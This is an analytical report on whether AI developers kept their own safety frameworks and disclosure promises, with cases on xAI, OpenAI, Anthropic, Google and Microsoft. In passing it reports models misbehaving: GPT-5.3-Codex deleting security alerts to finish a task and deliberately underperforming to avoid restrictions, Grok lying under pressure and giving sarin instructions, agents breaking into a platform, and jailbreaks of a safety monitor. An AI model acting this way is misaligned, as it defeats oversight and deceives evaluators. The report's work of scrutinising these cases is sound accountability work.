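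In August 2025, after Google had published detailed safety results, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. They objected that the results had taken more than a month to appear, and asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

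There is little dispute that for about three weeks the public could use a leading model that had no card. Calling the release experimental is a weak defence, since the White House promise covered public releases and this was one. A better defence is that the promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline, so a report published three weeks late still counts. The verdict is therefore "ambiguous", although a safety report is most useful on the day people start using the model. Nolan and Kahn also suggest that Google may have broken the Seoul promise by not answering questions about outside testers. That seems too strong, because a promise to explain outsiders' involvement doesn't oblige a company to answer a particular reporter in a particular week.

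Google was not the only developer to publish a card late. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without any published safety testing, although xAI had also made the Seoul promises. xAI published the Grok 4 card in August.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the day of deployment, so a three-week delay would clearly break the law. As a result, allegations about missing documents have become legal allegations. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models.

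A missing document is less obvious when a developer relies on an earlier model's card. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card.

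Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing fits both this inference and Google's account, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score much higher with the same underlying model. Which model Deep Think ran on is "not decidable" from outside. But the performance increase, from 31.1% to 84.6%, looks material by any ordinary standard, so the framework called for new evaluations whichever model was underneath. Google says it carried some out, but the public has no evidence of this beyond Google's statement.

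### Grok Code Fast 1: a score above the limit

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made deploying a model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then asks it again in a setting that favours a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

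xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model designed to write software, came out six days after the date on the framework. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, compared the two figures in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). The Information covered the finding the week California's governor signed SB 53, and reported that xAI had violated its own policy. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

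xAI had given its reasons in the card, without mentioning that the score exceeded the limit. It did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking. The high score, it suggested, might partly reflect safety training that taught the model to answer any question without clear criminal intent.

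These reasons don't fit the criterion, which applies to "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models or weak ones. In the same card, xAI notes that customers can use the model for general-purpose chat through its API. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger concern for a model that acts on a computer than for one that only chats.

xAI had a better defence that it did not use. Near the end of the framework it reserves the right to "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment, and allows that for some types of release "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies. Stein-Perlman, who describes the MASK criterion as unconditional, does not deal with this passage. It weakens the case that xAI was strictly bound. But the example xAI gives is a model with hacking skills that goes only to trusted defenders, which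 is a long way from a coding model on general sale. xAI also never argued that the benefits of this release outweighed a failed test. It argued that the failure was unimportant.

The verdict is "inconsistent", and it is about as firm as this method can produce. The rule and the card both give a number for the same test, and xAI published both within a week, so no one outside the company had to estimate anything.

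xAI's other numerical criterion is a different matter. A deployed system had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry. In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, xAI reports that the model answered none of the requests in a broader set covering many kinds of crime, but gives no result for the internal set. Stein-Perlman pointed out that readers could not tell whether the model had met this criterion. That part of the comparison is "not decidable".

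xAI faced no legal penalty for exceeding its own limit in August 2025, but that changed when SB 53 took effect. xAI had issued a new framework on 31 December, which it said complied with the law (xAI, 2025). The MASK limit stayed in xAI's policy until June 2026, so xAI had a legal duty to respect it for about six months. By then xAI had released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports at 49%, just inside the limit. An outsider can't tell whether the newer model was more honest in general or whether xAI had trained it towards the test.

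### How AI Lab Watch works

Stein-Perlman's post on xAI is a good example of how one person can do this checking. He starts with the exact wording of the policy clause and asks whether any condition in it would excuse the result. He looks for thresholds the developer has not reported on. He also compares the developer's practice with its competitors', which helps show whether a gap comes from a hard technical problem or a lack of effort.

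Stein-Perlman also keeps earlier copies of system cards. The first version of xAI's Grok 4 card described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had found that the model without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. Stein-Perlman found that xAI removed the references to the institute on 21 or 22 August 2025 without announcing the change. The card kept its 20 August date and still relied on unnamed "third-party testing" to claim that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional. Stein-Perlman called this somewhat suspicious but said he did not know what had happened. His caution is justified, since the institute may have asked xAI to remove its name.

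Stein-Perlman also tested Grok 4 himself. In the model's system card, xAI reported that it answered at most about 1% of harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it. After xAI published that figure, he asked the model for detailed instructions for making the nerve agent sarin, and it complied. A week later it no longer did. One request is weak evidence about the average rate, but it is enough to show that xAI's test set lacked something basic. He guessed that the set contained mainly requests that openly stated a harmful purpose.

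He thinks xAI broke its MASK rule, but also that following it would have done very little for safety. MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues goals of its own. A model with such goals might behave well in any test it recognised. The rule's 50% limit on lying is also looser than it sounds, because the remaining answers can be evasive rather than honest. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

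The weakness of the approach is that it depends on one person's judgement. Stein-Perlman has strong views about what good safety work looks like, and he calls the xAI threshold "comically bad". But a reader can check his main finding against the two documents in two minutes, without sharing his opinions. In September 2025, he wrote that xAI had not replied to his criticism of its framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a rule reinterpreted at launch

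The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about how to interpret a rule. It involves the first prominent allegation that a developer broke SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI launched the model.

The rule comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lists the risks and required safeguards for each capability threshold. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, at OpenAI's High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. A misaligned model here is one that causes harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

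In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, OpenAI called the model's release "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain" and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". This was a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, and OpenAI could not rule out that it was capable enough to qualify.

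Most of the safeguards in the card are against malicious customers. Much later in the card, OpenAI discusses misalignment and explains that it had begun monitoring its staff's use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier. The monitoring reviews what the model did only afterwards, so it doesn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI sets out how its protections reduce a risk, how well they work and what risk remains.

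In a note, OpenAI writes that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cybersecurity capability needs misalignment safeguards for internal use. It had meant that a model needs them when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law. The group argued that OpenAI had classified the model as High, which triggers misalignment safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have in place. It also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.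 If the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which write their own plans, can change them, and must only follow them and be honest about them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. A spokesperson said that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations. The spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the autonomy finding, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

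### Which reading fits the text

The phrase "in conjunction with" was already in the framework before the launch. It appears in the column on risks, where OpenAI explains that a model with both long-range autonomy and hacking skill might bypass the company's controls. The safeguards column has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

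Two other passages bear on the question, and they support different readings. The first is the framework's separate table of "research categories", which are abilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure. For long-range autonomy, one of these categories, the listed response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked area. Read alone, that would cover every model at High, including all those that OpenAI has treated as High in biology since ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It makes more sense as a response for models that already have long-range autonomy. This helps OpenAI, because it suggests that the framework does connect misalignment safeguards with autonomy.

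The other passage helps the critics. It lists the arguments OpenAI may use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement, it can hardly also be a reason the requirement never applied. On this view, OpenAI could have used the same argument it gave Fortune, but it had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, with the evidence and its limitations written down for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI mentions such a report only for misuse by customers, and its remark about the monitoring suggests it had none for misalignment.

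The critics' reading is better, because a person looking up what OpenAI must do at High would go to the column headed "safeguard guidelines" and find an instruction with no exception. But a checker needs a consistent way to decide when a second reading justifies the verdict "ambiguous", or developers could excuse any violation by proposing one. A reasonable test is whether text the developer published before the dispute supports the second reading. OpenAI's reading has a little such support, so the verdict is "ambiguous", although the text on balance favors the critics.

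The timing also counts against OpenAI. The clause is about internal deployment, and OpenAI wrote in the card that it had already deployed GPT-5.3-Codex internally. Even if OpenAI had always read the rule narrowly, the public learned of that reading only on launch day. The framework provides no outside check on such readings. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

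### The proxy tests

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the next question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this. It relied on proxies, which test something related that is easier to measure, and named only one, TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

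Other results in the same card bear on autonomy, and some are awkward for OpenAI. The company tested the model on Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model triggered security alerts that blocked it from finishing, so it found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult security work for tens of hours.

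Other results support OpenAI's position. The security company Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which measures how well a model plans and carries out multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions. It also failed Cyber Range's hardest scenarios. Working for many hours on a problem set by a person is also less than running a whole attack undirected, so the results overall don't establish that the model met OpenAI's definition.

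Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, in some cases after reasoning that a poor score would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment. Apollo saw this on subjects such as biology and chemistry rather than in tests of autonomy, but a developer that relies on a model's poor results still has to consider whether the model underperformed deliberately. Apollo also warned that the model's improved skill at sabotage may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of those.

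OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same card. It treated the model as High for hacking ability because it could not rule High out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it treated the model as below the threshold because it did not "yet have evidence" that the model was above it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule. The framework does not require equal caution about both, so this is a criticism of OpenAI's judgement rather than a separate breach. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is "not decidable" from public material.

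### No ruling so far

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator has announced a decision on GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the California Attorney General's office, which enforces SB 53, declined to tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

The Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over a different matter. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the case centres on a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

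The July attack revived the argument about the February launch. Johnston told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. By then, critics were also arguing that OpenAI had reached its Critical threshold. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is poor evidence of what that model could do in February. But OpenAI can no longer use its February defence for the newer models, because even on its own reading of the policy, a model with both abilities needs the safeguards.

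If the Attorney General ever takes up the February case, SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards", given how OpenAI understood its own rule. The exception would not excuse a breach of the law's separate requirement to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the clause requires.

### Why a card seldom shows that a safeguard works

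A system card can be strong evidence that a developer broke a rule, because the developer is reporting something against its own interest. xAI, for example, had no reason to invent a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. A developer's report that its safeguards work is weaker evidence, because the developer benefits from that result and chose the tests, the version of the model and the results to include.

Even a detailed and candid card can leave it unclear whether the developer followed its policy. The GPT-5.3-Codex card is far more informative than most about protections against malicious hackers. OpenAI hired testers who spent 3,526 hours attacking the automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests. In one campaign, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get round the safeguards on every request in a test set, and found six complete and fourteen partial ones. In another, they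 submitted 279 cases they believed the monitor should have caught, and OpenAI's experts confirmed 132 of them. On a set of deliberately hard examples, the monitor missed about one in nine of the model's dangerous answers, and about three quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard in its framework. It argued that attackers would need a lot of effort to get past the monitor, and that the monitor was only one layer, since the company also tracks suspicious accounts and can ban them. That may well be true, but "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so no test result could contradict it in the way that 71.9% contradicts a limit of 50%. OpenAI could have reported the same six jailbreaks and concluded that the safeguards were inadequate.

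One result shows how much depends on facts outside the card. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when it had 200 attempts at each. That sounds like a failure of the safeguards. But suppose every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding. Then:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.778, which gives p ≈ 0.0075

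On that simplified assumption, fewer than one attempt in a hundred gets through. Whether this is good enough depends on how quickly OpenAI notices an account that has made dozens of forbidden requests, and the card has no figures on that. OpenAI also left details that attackers might use out of the public version. That is a fair reason for withholding them, but outsiders can't repeat the assessment without them.

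The hired testers also worked with earlier models than the one OpenAI released, starting with GPT-5.2-Thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times during the testing. It disclosed these differences and thought that the newer model would probably not change the results much. It also revised its policy on which content counts as dangerous, so some of the testers' findings used definitions that no longer applied at launch.

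Developers also publish figures that their policies set no limit for. xAI reported in the Grok Code Fast 1 card that attackers hijacked the model in 26.9% of attempts on AgentDojo, a test in which they try to divert a model from its task to something harmful, such as stealing private data. In a coding agent, that is arguably more worrying than a tendency to lie. But xAI's framework set no limit on the hijacking rate, so the result could not violate it.

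## What launch announcements reveal about earlier use of a model

Companies often launch a product with praise from customers who have already tried it. When the product is an AI model, this praise can show that someone outside the company had access before the announcement. The praise is persuasive only if the customer really used the model, and the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides allow an advertisement to present someone as a user of a product only if that person was one.

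The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix security flaws in important software. The launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and stated that many partners had "already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks". Anthropic published its discussion of the model's risks the same day. It had promised in its policy to publish such a discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, so the partners' earlier use raised the question of whether the discussion was late.

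### What the partners' statements show

*Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026), published on launch day, 7 April, quotes six partners. Only Palo Alto Networks, a security company, indicated when it had used the model. It said it had had access "over the past few weeks" and had found vulnerabilities that older models missed. Amazon Web Services said it had been testing the model in its own security operations and on critical code, and Microsoft said the model had improved on earlier ones on its security benchmark. These two statements imply that the model was in use before launch, but they don't show for how long.

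The other three of the six testimonials are weaker evidence of early use. Cisco referred to its work with "these models", which could include older ones. CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation praised the project without saying they had used Mythos Preview.

People writing launch posts are probably not thinking about the safety policy, so they have little reason to hide early access, but they do have a reason to make it sound long and thorough. They could, for example, describe two and a half weeks as "several weeks". It also helps to check which version the customer had, because they may have started with an earlier snapshot than the one the developer announced.

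In this case, a news report from before the launch gives a firmer date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft launch post in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. When Fortune asked about the draft, Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were testing the model and called this standard practice across the industry. This confirmation dates the earlier use better than the launch post does, because Anthropic was answering a reporter's questions on a known day.

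The exact day the first customer got the model is not public, but public statements narrow it down. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published at launch, the company wrote that it deployed the model internally first and then released it to "a small set of external customers". Internal use began on 24 February, according to the system card. The first customers therefore got the model between 24 February and 26 March, 12 to 42 days before the company published the update.

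| Date of event (2026) | Event | Date the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect | 24 February |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | 7 April |
| 24 February to 26 March | First outside customers get the model at some point in this period | 26 March |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect | 2 April |
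| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the launch post, system card and risk discussion | 7 April |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 of the policy takes effect | 8 July |

Version 3.0 took effect on the day internal use began. No public evidence connects the two events, but the timing makes the check simpler because version 3.0 governed all internal use until 2 April.

### Did the partners' access count as public deployment?

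Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains two promises to publish a risk discussion between the regular risk reports. One applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model it determines is significantly more capable than any in the latest risk report. The discussion must explain how the new model changes that report's analysis.

The dispute is about the words "publicly deploy", which the policy doesn't define, and not about whether Mythos Preview was capable enough. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the previous risk report.

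*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post by an outside critic, argues that Anthropic probably broke this promise. In the system card, Anthropic cites its duty to publish a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, and then provides one, which suggests it thought the April launch had triggered the duty. But that launch was limited to the named partners and just over 40 other organisations. If that counted as a public deployment, the critic sees no principled reason why giving the model to the first partners a few weeks earlier did not. The critic adds that the early partners run so much of the world's software that they are close to the worst places to put a model that might be misaligned.

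A commenter who does not work at Anthropic replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the general public can use the model, and none of them could. This commenter thought the system card passage was probably just careless, and that Anthropic might have copied it from an earlier card or written it when it still planned a general release. Another commenter rejected that defence, arguing that Anthropic repeatedly implies it will do something and then, when people complain, points out that it never technically promised to.

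Anthropic's documents don't settle the matter, because it uses "release" in both senses. It wrote in the system card that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners", but in a footnote a few pages later it wrote that "the model has not been released". It also called the model unreleased in the launch post. Willison (2026) also used the narrow sense in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, writing on launch day that Anthropic "didn't release" the model.

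The policy is also unclear. It divides models into publicly deployed and internally deployed, with no category in between. This supports the critic, since a model used at Palo Alto Networks is not internal to Anthropic. But the policy also calls the first group "our public models", and few people would call a model public if only invited organisations could use it.

The risk discussion that Anthropic published in April is also weaker evidence of a public deployment than it looks. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. Mythos Preview met that condition, so Anthropic had a reason to publish its Alignment Risk Update whether or not the launch was a public deployment. The critic's best evidence is therefore the system card passage, which quotes "significantly more capable" from the public-deployment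 clause, although Anthropic replaced the policy's "publicly deploy" with "release" there.

There are three possible readings, and they lead to very different results.

| What counts as public deployment | When the duty arose | The 7 April discussion was |
|---|---|---|
| General availability | It had not arisen | Earlier than required |
| The April launch, but not the earlier access | 7 April | On time |
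| Any customer's access | Between 24 February and 26 March | 12 to 42 days late |

The verdict is "ambiguous". The first reading best fits the ordinary meaning of "public". The second fits the system card, but the critic is right that it is hard to justify. The third fits the purpose of the clause, since a model can pose risks before it is announced.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations to its roughly 50 initial partners. On the first reading, a model in use at 200 organisations worldwide would still not be publicly deployed, and neither would one at 2,000, as long as each needed an invitation. The policy's other promise narrows this gap, because it covers internal use and Anthropic's staff will normally be using such a model too, but it is harder to enforce.

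The critic would define public deployment as any deployment outside Anthropic. That definition would need an exception for testers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government bodies and other outside groups to evaluate its risks, and used their results in its own assessment, so it could not have published the assessment before giving them the model. California's SB 53 already has such an exception, and Anthropic could use the law's definition.

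Even that definition would leave room for argument here. Anthropic told Fortune that its early customers were testing the model, which suggests evaluation. But Palo Alto Networks was using it to find vulnerabilities and Amazon was running it on critical code, which sounds more like ordinary use, although Amazon also said it was helping to harden the model. Outsiders would need to see the customer agreements to know whether the access was mainly for evaluation, so the question is "not decidable" under California's definition. The critic does not allege that Anthropic broke the law.

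### A clock that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's other promise is to publish the same kind of risk discussion within 30 days of "determining" that an internally deployed model is in scope. Under version 3.0, an internal model is in scope if Anthropic determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Models that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research are always in scope.

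Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the risk discussion appeared 42 days later. That sounds like a missed deadline, but the 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. Let d be the number of days between the start of internal use and the determination. The deadline is then day d + 30, and Anthropic met it if:

d + 30 ≥ 42, which gives d ≥ 12

Day 12 was 8 March. If Anthropic determined that the model was in scope on the very first day, the discussion was due on 26 March and came 12 days late. If it did so on 7 March, the discussion was one day late. If it did so on 8 March or later, the discussion was on time, and if it never did so, there was no deadline to miss. (The critic counts the day of the determination as the first of the 30, which moves each deadline forward by a day.)

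Anthropic has not published d, the date it decided the model was in scope. The two dates outsiders have, 24 February and 7 April, are equally consistent with Anthropic keeping its promise and breaking it. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to decide by any particular time. A company could use a powerful model internally for six months, decide in the sixth month that it was in scope, publish 29 days later and still meet the literal terms of its promise. This could happen without bad faith if someone were busy or reluctant to make a difficult decision early.

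It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview was in scope. Anthropic concluded in the Alignment Risk Update that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and reported that its staff used the model widely in research, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent. In February, the company had also been worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. However, the model passed that review, and Anthropic found that it did not dramatically change the assessment of risks from chemical and biological weapons or automated research.

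Much depends on the meaning of "significant". The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, and its answer was that Mythos Preview should have been in scope. On that reading, "above and beyond" already makes a comparison, so "significant" must describe the size of the increase and not the total risk. The critic was less sure, and this doubt seems right, because an increase can itself be too small to be significant, and a risk that has risen but is still very low may be an example. As the critic suggests, Anthropic could have settled the question with one sentence in the Alignment Risk Update stating whether the increase was significant.

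The verdict on the internal promise is "not decidable". Even if everyone agreed that the model was in scope, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the discussion was late without knowing when the company reached that conclusion.

Other parts of version 3.0 could eventually lead to the date of the determination becoming public. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will cover past decisions to deploy in-scope models internally between reports, so the date may appear in a later one, such as the August 2026 report. It also promises to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. A reviewer with access to internal records could find the date quickly if it was recorded.

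A better rule would count the time limit from the first day of internal use. Anthropic has already disclosed that date for Mythos Preview, so the change would not require it to reveal anything more sensitive than it already has. The critic would prefer Anthropic to decide whether a model is in scope before staff start using it, because the decision relies partly on tests for sabotage, which is a risk from the first day. Either change would make the promise much easier to check.

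The critic does not think the timing of the discussion mattered much for catastrophic risk, but worries that a company that cannot reliably follow its own checklist will do worse when it has to make harder decisions in a hurry. The worry is reasonable in general, but one ambiguous case and one that cannot be settled are weak evidence that Anthropic has this problem.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic has since revised both promises.

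| Version | An internal model is in scope if it could pose | A public deployment needs a discussion if the model is significantly more capable than |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | Significant risks above and beyond those of Anthropic's public models | Any model in the latest risk report |
| 3.1 (2 April) | Significant risks beyond those of models covered by an earlier risk report | Any model in the latest risk report |
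| 3.4 (8 July) | Risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models covered by an earlier risk report | All models whose major risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed what an internal model is compared with. It took effect 37 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began, so it could not have excused missing an earlier deadline. Anthropic had already published its first risk report, and the system card compares Mythos Preview with it, so the critic is wrong to suggest that the new wording might have excluded the model for lack of an earlier report. That report covered Opus 4.6, which was also the company's most capable public model, so the old and new comparisons would have given much the same result.

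The edit could matter more for later models. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to compare each internal model with what the public could already use. Under version 3.1, once a risk report covers a powerful unreleased model, the next internal model is in scope only if it is significantly riskier than that one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes clear that "significantly" describes the increase in risk, since an internal model's risks must now "significantly exceed" those of earlier models. The internal promise used to cover all the policy's capability thresholds but no longer covers chemical and biological weapons. The 30-day rule also has a further condition, that Anthropic must provide a separate discussion only if the new model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed in public, whether in a risk report, a system card or elsewhere.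 According to the changelog, the company had revised its approach to these discussions in version 3.3, on 26 May, seven weeks after the Mythos Preview launch.

Version 3.4 does not address the critic's two main complaints. The 30 days still run from "determining", and Anthropic has no deadline for making that determination. The policy also still does not define public deployment, although a definition would take one sentence. In October 2024, after an ambiguity in its first policy had caused trouble, Anthropic wrote that it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities".

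Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the criticism. No one commented on the post on the company's behalf, and its account of the May revision doesn't mention the dispute.

### Bing and GPT-4

The same thing happened before any developer had a safety framework. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. It said Bing ran on a next-generation OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, but didn't name it. On 14 March, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published a system card describing its risks. The same day, Microsoft confirmed in a blog post that Bing was running on GPT-4 and that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had already tried an early version.

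People had been using a form of GPT-4 in Bing for 35 days before OpenAI published its account of the risks. During that time, journalists and other users reported that Bing had insulted and threatened people. Neither company had a safety framework to breach, so the launch post revealed early use but not a broken commitment. Microsoft had a commercial reason to disclose the early use, because it could tell customers that they had used GPT-4 before everyone else.

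Microsoft had also run an earlier test that it did not advertise. In June 2024, the New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's account of a 2022 test of the new Bing in India. The researcher said he had been told that Microsoft went ahead without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

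Microsoft voluntarily disclosed the five weeks of preview use on the day GPT-4 launched, when it was good publicity. The Indian test took about a year and a half to become public, and it did only because a former employee of Microsoft's partner talked to a newspaper.

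## What staff say in talks, podcasts and posts

Current employees sometimes accidentally reveal how their company uses its models when they talk about their work. In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at xAI, gave an interview to the podcast *Relentless*. He worked on Macrohard, xAI's project to build AI agents that can do anything an office worker does on a computer. Ghori said xAI had started testing some of these agents, which it calls "human emulators", internally "as employees".

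Several colleagues seem to have mistaken xAI's virtual employees for people. In eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026), Ghori describes getting messages asking why someone who reported to him on the organisation chart was not in that day. The employee was an AI. Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees* quotes another story from the interview, in which a virtual employee agreed to help a colleague and told him to come to its desk, where he found nothing. Ghori also said that one engineer was rebuilding xAI's core production software interfaces with about 20 agents.

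Days after the interview came out, Ghori announced that he had left xAI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* presents the interview as the cause, but the article reports only that many people believe this. Business Insider asked xAI, Musk and Ghori about the departure, and none of them gave a reason, according to Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*. Even if Ghori lost his job because of the interview, his remarks about virtual employees may not have been the reason. He also said that xAI had built its data centres quickly by using temporary permits of a kind meant for carnivals, which was at least as awkward for the company.

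### How to grade a remark

The value of a remark like Ghori's depends on whether the speaker knows the facts first-hand, how precise the remark is, when the events happened, what the speaker gains by making it, and whether a recording survives. It makes sense to grade each claim separately, since one interview can contain both first-hand accounts and hearsay.

| Ghori's claim | How he would know | Precision | Value as evidence of internal use |
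|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues asked him about an absent report who was an AI | He received the messages | "Multiple times", no dates | Strong |
| One engineer and about 20 agents were rebuilding core software | He worked at the company, but his role in the rebuild is unclear | A rough number, and "right now" | Fairly strong |
| A colleague went to a virtual employee's desk | He does not say he was there | No name or date | Weak |
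| The emulators work perhaps eight times as fast as a person | He worked on the project | "Maybe, maybe more" | Weak |
| xAI wants to run a million emulators | He knew the team's plans | A round number, no date | None, because it is a plan |

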